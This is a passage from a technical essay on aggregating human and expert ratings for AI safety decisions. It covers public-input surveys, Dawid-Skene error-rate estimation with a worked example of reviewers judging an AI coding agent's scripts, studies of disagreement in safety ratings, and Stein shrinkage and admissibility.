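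AI companies have asked the public about such decisions, mostly through surveys. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a chatbot or added their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compares a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on the company's standard principles. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It found broad agreement and adopted changes based on the disagreements. More recently, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in ways to gather public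 input, to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

A sample of 1,000 people is better suited to estimating an average than to finding the worst-off. If they vote on a rule, the standard error of the overall result is at most 1.6 percentage points. But a group that makes up 1% of the population has about ten members in the sample, and its standard error can be as high as 16 points. Anthropic's Public Record survey found broad consensus among Americans about AI, with most of the disagreement in how strongly people held their views. A yes-or-no vote on a rule doesn't record that strength, so it would miss most of the disagreement the survey found.

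## When raters are witnesses: the loss of those who bear the error

Whether a script from an AI coding agent will erase a user's files is a question of fact, like whether it is dangerous to take ibuprofen with warfarin. The people who review the script are witnesses to that fact, which no survey can establish.

When a reviewer passes a dangerous script, the user loses the files and the reviewer usually loses nothing. Under the fourth answer, the aggregator should choose the decision with the lowest expected loss for the people who live with the result, and a reviewer's error matters only if it changes that decision. Reviewers have no grounds for complaint if their votes get little weight, because the aim isn't to represent their opinions. But this approach requires knowing how often each reviewer errs in each direction and how large a loss each kind of wrong decision causes.

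### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

If the developer later learned which scripts were dangerous, it could count each reviewer's mistakes, but often nobody finds out. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addressed this problem for patient records, where observers may record different answers and the patient's true response is unknown.

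Their model gives every case a hidden true label. Here each output is either dangerous or safe, and a proportion $\pi$ of outputs are dangerous. Each rater $j$ has an error-rate table with a hit rate $h_j$ and a false-alarm rate $f_j$:

| Truth | Rater flags | Rater passes |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | $h_j$ | $1-h_j$ |
| Safe | $f_j$ | $1-f_j$ |

With more than two labels, the table has a row for each true label and a column for each reported one. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the key assumption that raters' answers are independent given the true label. Under this assumption, two reviewers may both miss a danger, but one's miss doesn't make the other's more likely.

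The developer could easily estimate the tables from the true labels, or the labels from the tables, but it knows neither, so the method alternates between estimating each. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if rater $j$ flags output $i$ and 0 otherwise.

1. Guess the probability $\mu_i$ that each output is dangerous. The usual first guess is the share of raters who flagged it.
2. Estimate the tables from these guesses, counting an output with $\mu_i = 0.3$ as three-tenths of a dangerous output and seven-tenths of a safe one:

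$$h_j = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i y_{ij}}{\sum_i \mu_i}, \qquad f_j = \frac{\sum_i (1-\mu_i) y_{ij}}{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)}$$

3. Set $\pi$ to the average of the $\mu_i$, and use Bayes's rule to update each guess:

$$\frac{\mu_i}{1-\mu_i} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_j \left(\frac{h_j}{f_j}\right)^{y_{ij}}\left(\frac{1-h_j}{1-f_j}\right)^{1-y_{ij}}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

No round of the procedure makes the observed votes less probable under the model. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure," but Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) warn in *Learning From Crowds* that it may settle on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, and they recommend running it from several starting points.

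Raykar and colleagues developed their version for radiology, where confirming a cancer may require a biopsy. They took 2,115 regions on mammograms with known biopsy results and simulated the verdicts of one expert and seven novices. A simple vote count gave a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen benign region 87.2% of the time. Their method, which also used measurements from the images, raised this to 96.7%. The simulated radiologists made independent errors at fixed rates, as the model assumes, so the comparison favors the method. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the figures were 93.7% for the vote count and 94.4% for the method, a negligible difference for such a small sample.

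The method is still in use, now sometimes with AI systems as the raters. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses it to combine labels from two language models, starting from 400 human-labeled cases. Those cases are essential because two raters' votes alone provide too few numbers to determine two error-rate tables.

### One expert against four generalists

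Suppose 1% of an agent's scripts are dangerous, and a security expert and four generalists review each script. The expert flags 90% of dangerous scripts and 1% of safe ones. Each generalist flags 20% of dangerous scripts and 2% of safe ones. On one script, only the expert raises a flag.

A majority vote passes the script four to one. Bayes's rule starts from odds of 1 to 99 that the script is dangerous. The expert's flag multiplies them by 0.90/0.01 = 90. A generalist who passes the script multiplies them by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, because generalists pass most dangerous scripts too. If the five err independently, the odds are

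$$\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{0.90}{0.01}\times\left(\frac{0.80}{0.98}\right)^4 \approx 0.40$$

This is a probability of about 29%. The four generalists together have lowered it only from 48%.

A 29% chance of danger doesn't determine what to do. If a missed danger and a needless stop are equally bad, the developer should pass the script, because it is more likely safe than not. Suppose instead that a miss costs 20 times as much. Passing a script that is dangerous with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $20p$, and stopping it has an expected cost of $1-p$. Stopping is better whenever

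$$p > \frac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%$$

Here passing the script has an expected loss of 5.8 and stopping it has an expected loss of 0.7, so the developer should stop it. The decision would reverse only if at least 15 generalists, rather than four, had passed the script.

The table gives the expected results over 10,000 scripts, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Rule | Dangers missed | Needless stops | Total cost |
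|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83 | 1 | 1,670 |
| Follow the expert alone | 10 | 99 | 299 |
| Stop if $p$ exceeds 1/21 | 8 | 122 | 286 |

Majority vote makes the fewest mistakes, 84 compared with 130 for the last rule, but its loss is nearly six times as high. The generalists hardly matter under the last rule, because they change the verdict only when at least two of them flag a script that the expert passed.

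In this calculation, the ratio of 20 depends most on whose loss counts. The developer bears much of the loss from a needless stop, through delays and annoyed customers, while users and third parties bear most of the loss from a miss. At a probability of 29%, stopping is better whenever a miss is more than 2.5 times as bad as a needless stop. A developer that considered only its own losses might well set the ratio below 2.5 and pass the script.

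### When the error rates are wrong

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) notes that the assumption of independent errors often fails in practice. Raykar and colleagues concede that it fails in their own data, since nearly every radiologist recognizes an advanced cancer. How correlated errors affect the lone expert's flag depends on whether the developer already knows the error rates.

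If it does, correlation between the raters is unlikely to bring the probability of danger below the threshold. Suppose that the generalists all rely on the same scanning tool and always vote alike. Their four votes are then only as informative as one, and the probability rises to 43%. Other patterns of correlation lower the probability, but there is a limit. The generalists together can flag at most 4 × 20% = 80% of dangerous scripts, so the expert alone must flag at least 10% of them. The expert alone can flag at most 1% of safe scripts. A flag from the expert alone therefore raises the odds of danger at least tenfold, to a probability of at least 9%, which is still above the threshold.

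Correlation between raters is a greater danger when several of them flag the same script. If the expert passes a script and two generalists flag it, the probability is 6.4% when their votes are independent, which is enough to stop the script. If the two generalists always vote alike, the probability is 0.7%.

When the developer has to estimate error rates from the votes, shared errors can badly distort the estimates. If the four generalists always vote alike, the model that best fits the votes treats their verdict as the truth. It estimates that they make no errors and that the expert has a hit rate of 9%, because the expert flags only 9% of the scripts the generalists flag. Under this model, when the expert alone flags a script, the flag has no chance of being right.

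Even with independent errors, the estimates can improve slowly. When estimation starts from vote shares and there are enough scripts for chance not to matter, the first round puts the hit rates of the expert and the generalists at about 25% each. The next two rounds raise the expert's estimate to 31% and then 36%, still far from the true 90%.

Shrinking an expert's error rates toward everyone else's creates a similar problem. A developer may prefer to do this because reviewers see few dangerous scripts, which leaves the expert's rates uncertain. Raykar and colleagues do it with a prior, which acts like extra imaginary cases. Suppose the expert has caught nine of ten known dangers, and the developer adds 40 imaginary ones, of which the expert caught eight, to match the generalists' 20% hit rate. The expert's estimated hit rate falls to 17/50 = 34%. Safe scripts are plentiful, so the expert's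 false-alarm rate stays close to 1%, and the probability of danger is still 13%.

*TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) goes further. To curb overfitting, some of its models use one table for all raters or combine a shared table with individual ones. That would be a mistake here, though it may be sensible for a crowd of similar raters.

| Treatment of the five reviewers | Probability of danger | Decision |
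|---|---|---|
| True error rates, independent errors | 29% | Stop |
| True error rates, generalists always vote alike | 43% | Stop |
| True error rates, least favorable correlation | 9% | Stop |
| Expert's hit rate shrunk to 34% | 13% | Stop |
| Expert given a generalist's table | 4.3% | Pass |
| One average table for all five | 3.7% | Pass |
| Tables fitted to votes, generalists always vote alike | 0% | Pass |

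The decision to stop stays the same under a good deal of correlation and shrinkage, but it changes if the method no longer identifies who the expert is.

### When disagreement isn't error

All of this assumes there is a correct answer to whether something is dangerous, which is reasonable for a script that erases files. But two people reading a joke about religion may notice the same things and still disagree about whether it is harmful. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) explains that models in the Dawid–Skene tradition treat such disagreement as noise around one hidden label. If the expert flagged a script only because they had a stricter standard for acceptable code, 29% wouldn't be the probability of anything.

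In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated the resulting mistake. They split 150 raters into an 80% majority and a 20% minority, and had five raters label each of 500 items. The groups held opposite views on some items, and raters sometimes answered at random. As the share of contested items grew, the Dawid–Skene model and four other standard methods continued to recover the majority's view but increasingly failed to recover the minority's.

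The NUTMEG model allows a separate true label for each group, and it recovered both groups' views fairly well. Its estimates of raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for a similar, older model that allows only one true label. A developer using the older model might therefore dismiss careful raters because their group disagrees with the other. But NUTMEG requires the developer to specify each rater's group, and it assumes that everyone in a group would give the same answer when answering carefully. It also leaves the developer with two labels for a contested item and no way to choose between them.

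### What safety ratings show

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure disagreement about safety. The researchers had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They discarded 19 raters for careless work, such as answering suspiciously fast. A safety expert also labeled every conversation, and other experts checked the labels.

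The expert label and the majority vote differed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe," and in 4% it was the reverse. If the experts were right, the crowd erred mostly in the direction that the asymmetric losses above penalize more. But these were in-house experts who also write the rating guidelines, so they may have applied a stricter policy. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

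Three years later, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) did some of that work in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They described each DICES conversation by the concepts in it, fitted simple rules that predicted each rater's labels, and compared these with rules fitted to the expert labels. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the chatbot replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a response the instructions didn't clearly allow or forbid.

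Raters' judgments also sometimes differed by group. When a user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot changed the subject to Mount Everest, millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe while older ones accepted it. Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training when disagreement comes from misunderstanding, clearer policy when it comes from ambiguity, and deliberation when it comes from differences in values. They admit that ambiguity and differences in values are often hard to separate, because clarifying a policy usually means choosing whose values it follows.

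Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) set out in *PluriHarms* to study cases where people disagree. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests to an AI system, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. They selected 150 of the resulting 62,612 requests, mostly from the middle of the range. A hundred people in the United States then rated all 150 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100, guided by "their own values and judgment."

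Raters disagreed most about requests in the middle-to-high part of the intended range, from 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1. Features of the request, such as a risk to children or a risk of self-harm, explained 27.3% of the variance in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher harm ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

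These small percentages don't mean that the remaining disagreement is noise. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 one rater's scores for 100 requests and asked it to predict that rater's scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it used raters' mean scores to predict their mean scores on other requests. Because the two targets differ, a better test of stable differences is whether a rater's own data improve predictions for that rater. Raj found that they do. Correcting for how each rater used the scale reduced error by 9.66%.

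But a stable difference may come from a habit of giving high numbers, or from a misconception that leads to the same mistake every time, rather than from a difference in values. PluriHarms can't distinguish these explanations because its requests have no independently known level of harm.

Expertise doesn't always provide a correct answer either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to messages about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. They agreed least about suicide and self-harm, where a developer would most want to defer to them. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another emphasized keeping the person engaged, and the third considered cultural context.

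Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging the scores erases coherent clinical philosophies. The study had only three psychiatrists, so it shows that experts can disagree this much, not that they usually do. A clinical philosophy also consists partly of factual beliefs about what helps patients. There is a fact about whether a blunt referral to a crisis line makes a suicidal person safer, even if a psychiatrist can't learn it from reading one reply. Such disagreement leaves the developer uncertain about the danger, which may be a reason for caution when one kind of error does more harm than the other.

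### Flags or finer scores

In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked when an elaborate aggregator is worth using. They collected answers on an 11-point scale from 39 people in Thailand to 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable the respondent felt discussing politics with relatives. They used answers from up to 20 of these people to predict the distribution of answers among the other 19.

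The simple method shifted the distribution of observed answers toward a typical distribution. The elaborate method used a neural network that learned from other questions how each person's answers related to the group's. When answers were reduced to yes or no, the network needed about 17 people to match the simple method with 18. On a five-point scale it needed 44% fewer people, or about 10 instead of 18, and on the full scale it needed 54% fewer.

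The simple method estimates what share of the population would answer 3 or less by counting only how many observed answers are 3 or less, so it treats a 4 and a 10 the same. The network can learn that a particular person is usually harsh, in which case a mild score from that person suggests high scores from others. Yes-or-no answers give the network much less of this information to use.

The reduction in ratings is smaller once one counts the data needed to train the network. For a hypothetical reward-model project with 10,000 items rated on a five-point scale, Kagrecha and colleagues calculate a reduction of about 20%.

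Their finding about yes-or-no feedback doesn't apply to the five reviewers. The network predicted what other people would say, so one person's answer was about as good as another's. The reviewers' flags are evidence about the script, and the expert's flag is far stronger evidence than a generalist's. A developer could still borrow the idea of a finer scale. An expert who reports a 95% chance of danger, or a generalist who reports having no idea, gives the aggregator more information than a flag alone would.

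### Telling error from disagreement

A common way to deal with disagreement is to remove the items raters disagree on. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) describes the practice of treating low agreement as a sign that an item is too hard and excluding it from the training or test data. For the reviewers, this would remove every script that only the expert flagged.

Asking the same person twice is more informative. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the annotator who supplied the reference labels relabeled 232 camera frames after three months and changed 54% of the exact labels. But when the visibility ratings were reduced to good or poor, 89% of the frames rated both times kept the same label. The simpler labels are therefore much safer to treat as that person's judgment.

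*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses estimates of each rater's consistency to separate stable opinions from noise. On the measure that Raykar's group used for mammograms, a classifier of toxic comments scored 95% when the evaluation ignored disagreement among raters, but only 73% against individual raters' stable opinions.

Repeat ratings can't expose a consistent mistake. A reviewer who doesn't know that a certain command deletes files will approve it each time. To find such errors, the developer needs cases with known answers, which it can get by, for example, running scripts on an isolated machine with copies of real files. If a reviewer catches 90% of dangerous scripts, about 36 of them are enough to estimate that rate with a standard error of 5 points. If one script in a hundred is dangerous, finding 36 means checking about 3,600, so the developer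 may prefer to plant dangerous scripts among the ordinary ones. But planted dangers could be easier to spot than real ones, and would then make every reviewer look too good.

If the expert does much better than the generalists on the known cases, the aggregator should give the expert's lone flags on other scripts the weight that Bayes's rule assigns them. An expert who does no better but still flags far more scripts may be applying a stricter standard.

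Asking about facts and values separately also helps, as Coyne recommends. The reviewers can estimate the chance that a script will erase files, and the people whose files are at risk can say how bad that would be compared with a delay. Those people needn't agree on a number. At a 29% chance of danger, for example, they would want the developer to stop the script whether they think missing a dangerous script is five times or a hundred times as bad as stopping a safe one.

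## Does lower total error oblige anyone to shrink? The admissibility debate

Stein's theorem compares rules by their total risk. It implies nothing about which rule anyone should use without a further premise about what makes one rule better than another. In *The Philosophical Significance of Stein’s Paradox*, Vassend, Sober and Fitelson state this premise as (D): if one estimator dominates another, it is better.

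### The dominance premise

(D) is hard to reject when a single person bears every error. But one estimator dominates another only relative to a loss. James–Stein dominates the raw estimates when the loss is the sum of all raters' squared errors, so (D) makes it "better" only for someone who already accepts that sum as the loss. The pharmacist who scored the warfarin answer 10 needn't accept it, and neither need a statistician who doesn't judge estimators by expected loss at all.

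In *Why the Decision-Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference*, Spanos defends R. A. Fisher's objections to treating estimation as a decision problem. Spanos argues that this treatment suits Bayesian statistics but distorts frequentist statistics, which judges a method by its performance over repeated samples. As Vassend and colleagues report the position, the main aim of estimation is to pinpoint the true value, so an estimator that is biased, or that doesn't converge on the truth as data accumulate, is ruled out however low its risk. Spanos also asks where the information used to select a particular loss function is supposed to come from.

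Vassend and colleagues reply that real data are finite, and with finite data no estimator is even likely to hit the true value. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a raw estimate from one rating is unbiased but lands within 5 points of the truth only 20% of the time. They concede that the choice of a loss function is partly arbitrary but don't see why that should stop anyone from using one. They defend (D) only for people who want a small error from the data they have.

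The complaint about convergence doesn't apply to James–Stein. It removed 39% of each warfarin score's distance from the mean when everyone had rated the answer once, but only 10% when everyone had rated it four times, and with enough ratings it removes almost nothing. Bias is more serious because it pushes the same unusual raters' scores in the same direction every time. But that is an objection to who bears the error, and someone who accepts expected loss as a standard can raise it too. Spanos also asks where the loss function comes from. When the quantities belong to people, the uncomfortable answer is that it comes from whoever decides how much each person's error counts.

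Taken strictly, (D) would rule out James–Stein as well. Alvin Baranchik found estimators that dominate it in 1964, and Maruyama and Takemura derive a general class of them in *A new perspective on dominating the James–Stein estimator* (2025). Vassend and colleagues still think people may use James–Stein, because it is simple and the known rules that dominate it have only slightly lower risk. But a developer could use the same argument to defend the raw estimates when raters differ widely. For ten raters whose true values are each five standard deviations from the fixed point, Efron and Morris's bound guarantees only about a 2.5% reduction in risk.

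### One set of ratings, two estimators

Vassend and colleagues imagine two people who have the same data and background knowledge about three quantities. Ms. Multi-Tasker wants the smallest expected sum of squared errors. Mr. One-at-a-Timer cares about each quantity for its own sake and wants the smallest expected squared error on each. They argue that, given Stein's result, Ms. Multi-Tasker should shrink her estimates and Mr. One-at-a-Timer should keep the raw ones. On their underlying view, which they call *holistic pragmatism*, choosing whether to minimize error across a whole estimation problem or within each of its parts is a practical decision.

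This conflicts with evidentialism, the view that evidence alone should determine what a person believes. For an evidentialist, whether an estimator is good depends on the estimator, the quantity and the data; under holistic pragmatism, it also depends on the goals of the person estimating. Richard Rudner had already argued in 1953 that the evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends on the ethical consequences of error, much as the harm from a missed danger determined when to stop a script. In Stein's case, the stakes can be purely about accuracy. Both characters want to be close to the truth and measure closeness by squared error, but only one adds the errors up.

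With one warfarin score from each of ten people, a company that bears all ten errors might estimate 32 for the pharmacist who answered 10. Someone acting for that pharmacist might estimate 10 from the same scores. An aggregator's outputs are more like actions than beliefs because they steer training, and people with different aims often act differently on the same evidence. It would be odd if both numbers were reasonable as beliefs about the pharmacist's opinion. Sometimes nobody has a stake in the individual estimates. For example, *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) applies shrinkage to baselines in reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

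Mr. One-at-a-Timer's goal doesn't commit him to the raw estimates. No rule dominates them when he considers one quantity at a time, but the same is true of always reporting 50. If he has good reason to think the three quantities are close together, shrinkage will lower his expected error on each. Vassend and colleagues accept this, and hold that one objectively ought to shrink when doing so lowers total risk without raising any individual risk. Their example is the average heights of people in northern European countries, which background knowledge suggests are similar.

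### Foreign cars in Chicago

Raters of the same chatbot have something in common, but Stein's theorem also applies to unrelated quantities. Vassend and colleagues borrow an example from Efron and Morris, who added the percentage of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. Shrinking all 19 numbers toward their mean still lowers the total risk.

Suppose 18 of 45 sampled cars are foreign, which makes the sample about as noisy as one player's record. Applying Efron and Morris's calculation to the 19 numbers lowers the estimate from 40% to about 31%. If the statistician records the share of domestic cars instead, shrinkage lowers the estimate from 60% to about 47%. The two estimates add up to 78%, although every car is either foreign or domestic. Both calculations lower the expected total error, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

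Adding the cars also changes the players' estimates. The players' averages move 79% of the way to the group mean when pooled on their own, 71% with foreign cars added, and only 41% with domestic cars added, because a number far from the rest makes the whole list look more varied. The theorem guarantees that pooling all 19 is better than pooling none, but not that it is better than pooling only the players, so it can't justify including the cars.

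Vassend and colleagues think the dependence on coding is the real paradox. They cite a 1966 result by the statistician Lawrence Brown on translation-invariant estimators, for which adding a constant to the data adds the same constant to the estimate. When there are three or more quantities to estimate, some other estimator dominates even the best of these for a wide range of losses and distributions. Someone who cares only about total accuracy therefore has to accept estimates that depend on how the data are coded.

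This is less of a problem when all raters answer the same question on the same scale. If the developer reverses every score, so that 100 means dangerous instead of safe, shrinkage toward the raters' mean gives the same estimates, reversed. But a developer might pool answers to "How safe is this?" with answers to "How dangerous is this?". Suppose the two pharmacists had answered the question about danger, with scores of 80 and 90, and the laypeople had answered the one about safety. The ten numbers then average 81 and differ by less than noise alone would produce, so James–Stein with a nonnegative factor gives everyone 81, which converts to a safety score of 19 for both pharmacists. When all ten answered the question about safety, the rule put the pharmacists at 32 and 39. The pharmacists happen to do better when the developer mixes up the scales, although the guarantee about total risk covers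 both procedures.

### Targets picked from the data

The guarantee can fail if the developer chooses the target after looking at the scores. *Reversing the Stein Effect* (Perlman and Chaudhuri, 2012) illustrates this with a *Star Trek* story. The *Enterprise* has drifted a random distance from a space station. The crew knows the ship's position $X$ but not the station's position $\theta$, and wants to send a probe near the station. One officer remembers that shrinking $X$ toward any fixed point lowers the expected error, and everyone in the crew of 400 except Mr. Spock suggests a target. Spock discovers that the crew's home planets lie symmetrically around the ship and concludes that the probe should stay where it is.

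Let $W$ be the move that results from shrinking toward a randomly chosen home planet. Since the planets lie symmetrically around $X$, the average of $W$ is zero, and

$$E\left[\|X+W-\theta\|^2 \mid X\right] = \|X-\theta\|^2 + E\left[\|W\|^2 \mid X\right]$$

The move only adds scatter. The same would happen if a developer drew each rater's target from a symmetric distribution around that rater's own score. If the distribution had a standard deviation of 20 points and the developer moved each estimate halfway to its target, a risk of 100 would rise to 200. This does not contradict Stein's theorem, which assumes that the target stays fixed as $X$ varies, because here the target moves with $X$.

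Perlman and Chaudhuri conclude that shrinkage without reliable prior information is likely to make estimates worse. They side with the statistician George Barnard, who held that if a problem really is the same wherever one puts the zero point, the estimator should be too, which means using the raw estimate. *A Tribute to Charles Stein* (2012) calls their paper a cautionary tale but takes a more favorable view of Stein's discovery, arguing that prior information is worth using because shrinkage can be made to reduce error near any target chosen in advance.

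For a pool of raters, the advice not to shrink is too strict. Although the raters' mean comes from the data, shrinking toward it keeps the guarantee of lower total expected error when there are four or more raters. Averaging removes much of the noise from the target, and the formula allows for the rest. Vassend and colleagues therefore require only that the target be fairly stable from one dataset to the next. A scale from 0 to 100 also has two fixed ends and a middle, so its zero point isn't arbitrary. But a developer who tries several targets and keeps the one whose results look best can't rely on Stein's theorem.

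### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian picks the estimate with the lowest expected loss, given the data $D$ and a prior. For two raters, the expected total loss is

$$E\left[(\hat\theta_1-\theta_1)^2 \mid D\right] + E\left[(\hat\theta_2-\theta_2)^2 \mid D\right]$$

Total error is a sum in which each estimate appears in only one term, so minimizing the sum means minimizing each term separately. Vassend and colleagues use this to show a conflict with Stein's result. A Bayesian who considers two quantities independent will ignore the data on one when estimating the other, even if the goal is total accuracy.

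They present the separation as a consequence of independence, but it also holds for related quantities, because expectations always add. Ms. Multi-Tasker and Mr. One-at-a-Timer will report the same numbers if they are Bayesians with the same prior. Giving the pharmacist's error ten times the weight wouldn't change any estimate either, though it would change a common verdict, where a single number appears in every term. So for separate estimates, the dispute over whose loss counts becomes a dispute over the prior. A prior under which raters tend to resemble one another moves the estimate of the pharmacist's view toward the laypeople's, no matter whose loss the developer minimizes. A pharmacist who knows how unusual their view is would object to that prior.

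Vassend and colleagues suggest that Bayesians who want total accuracy could use a prior that produces shrinkage as a means to that end, without believing the prior. They also consider a Bayesian with a flat prior over all possible values, for whom shrinkage and the raw estimates have the same expected utility. They are equal because shrinkage saves almost nothing when the true values are very far from the target, and a flat prior on an infinite line puts all its weight very far away. They propose breaking the tie in favor of the rule with the lower risk.

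Angers and Berger argued in 1985 that Bayesians who are nearly certain that several problems are independent should estimate them separately. Under some strong assumptions, the separate estimates are less sensitive to the choice of prior. Vassend and colleagues concede this but maintain that anyone who cares mainly about total accuracy should still shrink the estimates toward a common point.

That goes further than the mathematics. Johnstone (2019), in *Larry Brown's Work on Admissibility*, describes a result of Brown's about *proper* priors, whose probabilities add up to 1. If each separate estimate is the Bayes estimate for a proper prior, no rule dominates the combination in total risk. Suppose a developer expects pharmacists to score the warfarin answer around 15 and laypeople around 80, with a standard deviation of 30 points for each group, and treats all ten people as independent. After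 one rating each, the pharmacist's rating of 10 becomes an estimate of 11.5. The estimates don't move toward a common point, and no pooling rule has lower total risk for every possible set of true scores.

So even a developer who cares only about the total can refuse to pool raters. Stein's theorem and (D) together rule out the raw estimates for such a developer, but they allow separate estimates based on proper priors. Johnstone adds that when the true values lie in a bounded range, as they do on a 0–100 scale, any separately admissible rules are also allowed, under some technical conditions. The raw estimate isn't separately admissible there, because it can fall outside the scale.

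### The rater who must never lose

A rater might demand that the aggregator never give them a higher risk than their raw estimate does, whatever the truth is. James–Stein doesn't meet this demand, and no rule that meets it can lower the rater's risk at any truth.

Suppose that some rule $\delta(X_1,\ldots,X_n)$ did this for rater 1. Its risk would never exceed $V_1$ and would be lower at some truth. Fix the other raters' true values as they are at that truth. Their readings then have a known distribution and are independent of rater 1's noise, so we can average the rule over them:

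$$g(x) = E\left[\delta(x, X_2, \ldots, X_n)\right]$$

The new rule $g$ uses only rater 1's reading. By *Jensen's inequality*, the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so for every $x$ and every $\theta_1$

$$\left(g(x)-\theta_1\right)^2 \le E\left[\left(\delta(x,X_2,\ldots,X_n)-\theta_1\right)^2\right]$$

Averaging both sides over $X_1$ shows that the risk of $g$ is never higher than the risk of $\delta$. So $g$ would dominate rater 1's raw estimate using only rater 1's data. But the raw estimate of a single normal mean is admissible, so no such $g$ exists, and no such $\delta$ does either.

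The admissibility of a single mean follows from a method that Colin Blyth published in 1951. Let the noise variance be 1, and suppose that $g$ dominated the raw estimate. Risk changes continuously with the true value, so the risk of $g$ would be below $1-\varepsilon$ on some interval of length $\ell$, for some positive $\varepsilon$. Now draw the true value from a normal prior with mean zero and a very large variance $A$. It falls in the interval with a probability of about $\ell/\sqrt{2\pi A}$, so on average $g$ would save at least about

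$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\ell}{\sqrt{2\pi A}}$$

The Bayes rule for this prior has an average risk of $A/(A+1)$, so no rule can save more than $1/(A+1)$. As $A$ grows, $1/\sqrt{A}$ falls more slowly than $1/(A+1)$, so $g$ would eventually have to save more than any rule can.

When the same method is applied to the total over $n$ raters, the interval becomes an $n$-dimensional box, whose probability falls like $A^{-n/2}$, while the largest possible saving is $n/(A+1)$. With three or more raters, the required saving falls faster than the possible one, and the contradiction disappears. With two, they fall at the same rate, so that case needs a finer argument. *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage* (Brown and Zhao, 2012) gives Stein's full result, which is that the raw estimates are jointly admissible for one or two means and inadmissible for three or more.

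No other rule can even match the raw estimate's risk at every truth. If one did, averaging the two would give a rule with lower risk than either, which the proof has just excluded. So the raw estimate is the only rule that meets the rater's demand. Vassend and colleagues remark that pooling one dataset with another may give a better estimate of a single quantity. Pooling may do so at some truths, but always with the possibility of a worse estimate at others.

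For some sets of true values, shrinkage helps every rater. Suppose that five raters have true values of 45 and five have true values of 55, with a noise variance of 100. A rule that moves each reading 80% of the way to 50 lowers every rater's risk from 100 to 20, and all ten would accept it if they knew the true values. But the same rule would give a rater whose true value is 80 a risk of 580, and the demand applies even if such a rater is very unlikely.

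Insisting that no rater's risk increase therefore means giving up a lot. Limited translation is still possible if a rater accepts a cap on the increase. A developer may also know enough to rule out the cases where shrinkage would raise a rater's risk. For example, if the noise variance is 100 and no one's true value can be more than 17 points from 50, the halfway rule raises no one's risk.

### How far the weights may vary

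In the plain total, one rater's gain can always make up for another's equal loss. Under the individual demand, no gain to others makes up for a rater's loss. Brown's work of 1975, which Johnstone describes, covers the positions in between. The loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n c_i(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i)^2$$

but the weights $c_i$ are uncertain. To dominate the raw estimates, a rule must have a weighted risk that is never higher, for any permitted weights and any truth, and is lower in at least one case.

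If the weights may be any nonnegative numbers, no rule dominates the raw estimates. This follows from the one-rater proof, because the permitted weights include 1 for one rater and 0 for everybody else, so a dominating rule would have to be safe for each rater separately. But if no rater's weight may be more than $K$ times another's, then with three or more raters some rule does dominate, for any finite $K$.

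A larger $K$ does require more cautious shrinkage. Let all noise variances be 1 and consider the rule $\hat\theta_i = (1-b/S)X_i$, which is James–Stein when $b=n-2$. Repeating the steps of Stein's proof with weights shows that this rule has lower weighted risk than the raw estimates at every truth if $b$ is positive and

$$b < 2\left(\frac{\sum_i c_i}{c_{\max}} - 2\right)$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest weight. For ten equally weighted raters the limit is 16, and James–Stein uses 8. If one rater may count three times as much as another, the weights could add up to as little as four times the largest one, so $b$ has to stay below 4. Setting it to 2 would give a quarter of the usual shrinkage. At $K=9$, one rater could have as much weight as the other nine combined. The limit is then zero, and no rule of this form works. Brown's theorem implies that other rules still do, although Vassend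 and colleagues note that Brown didn't propose explicit estimators for the different weightings.

Dominance can also hold when some ratios between raters' weights are unlimited. Suppose the raters belong to groups of at least three, and the weights vary by a limited factor within each group but without limit between groups. The developer can then lower the weighted risk by applying a suitable rule to each group separately, however the groups compare in importance. Dominance fails when each rater could be the only one with any weight.

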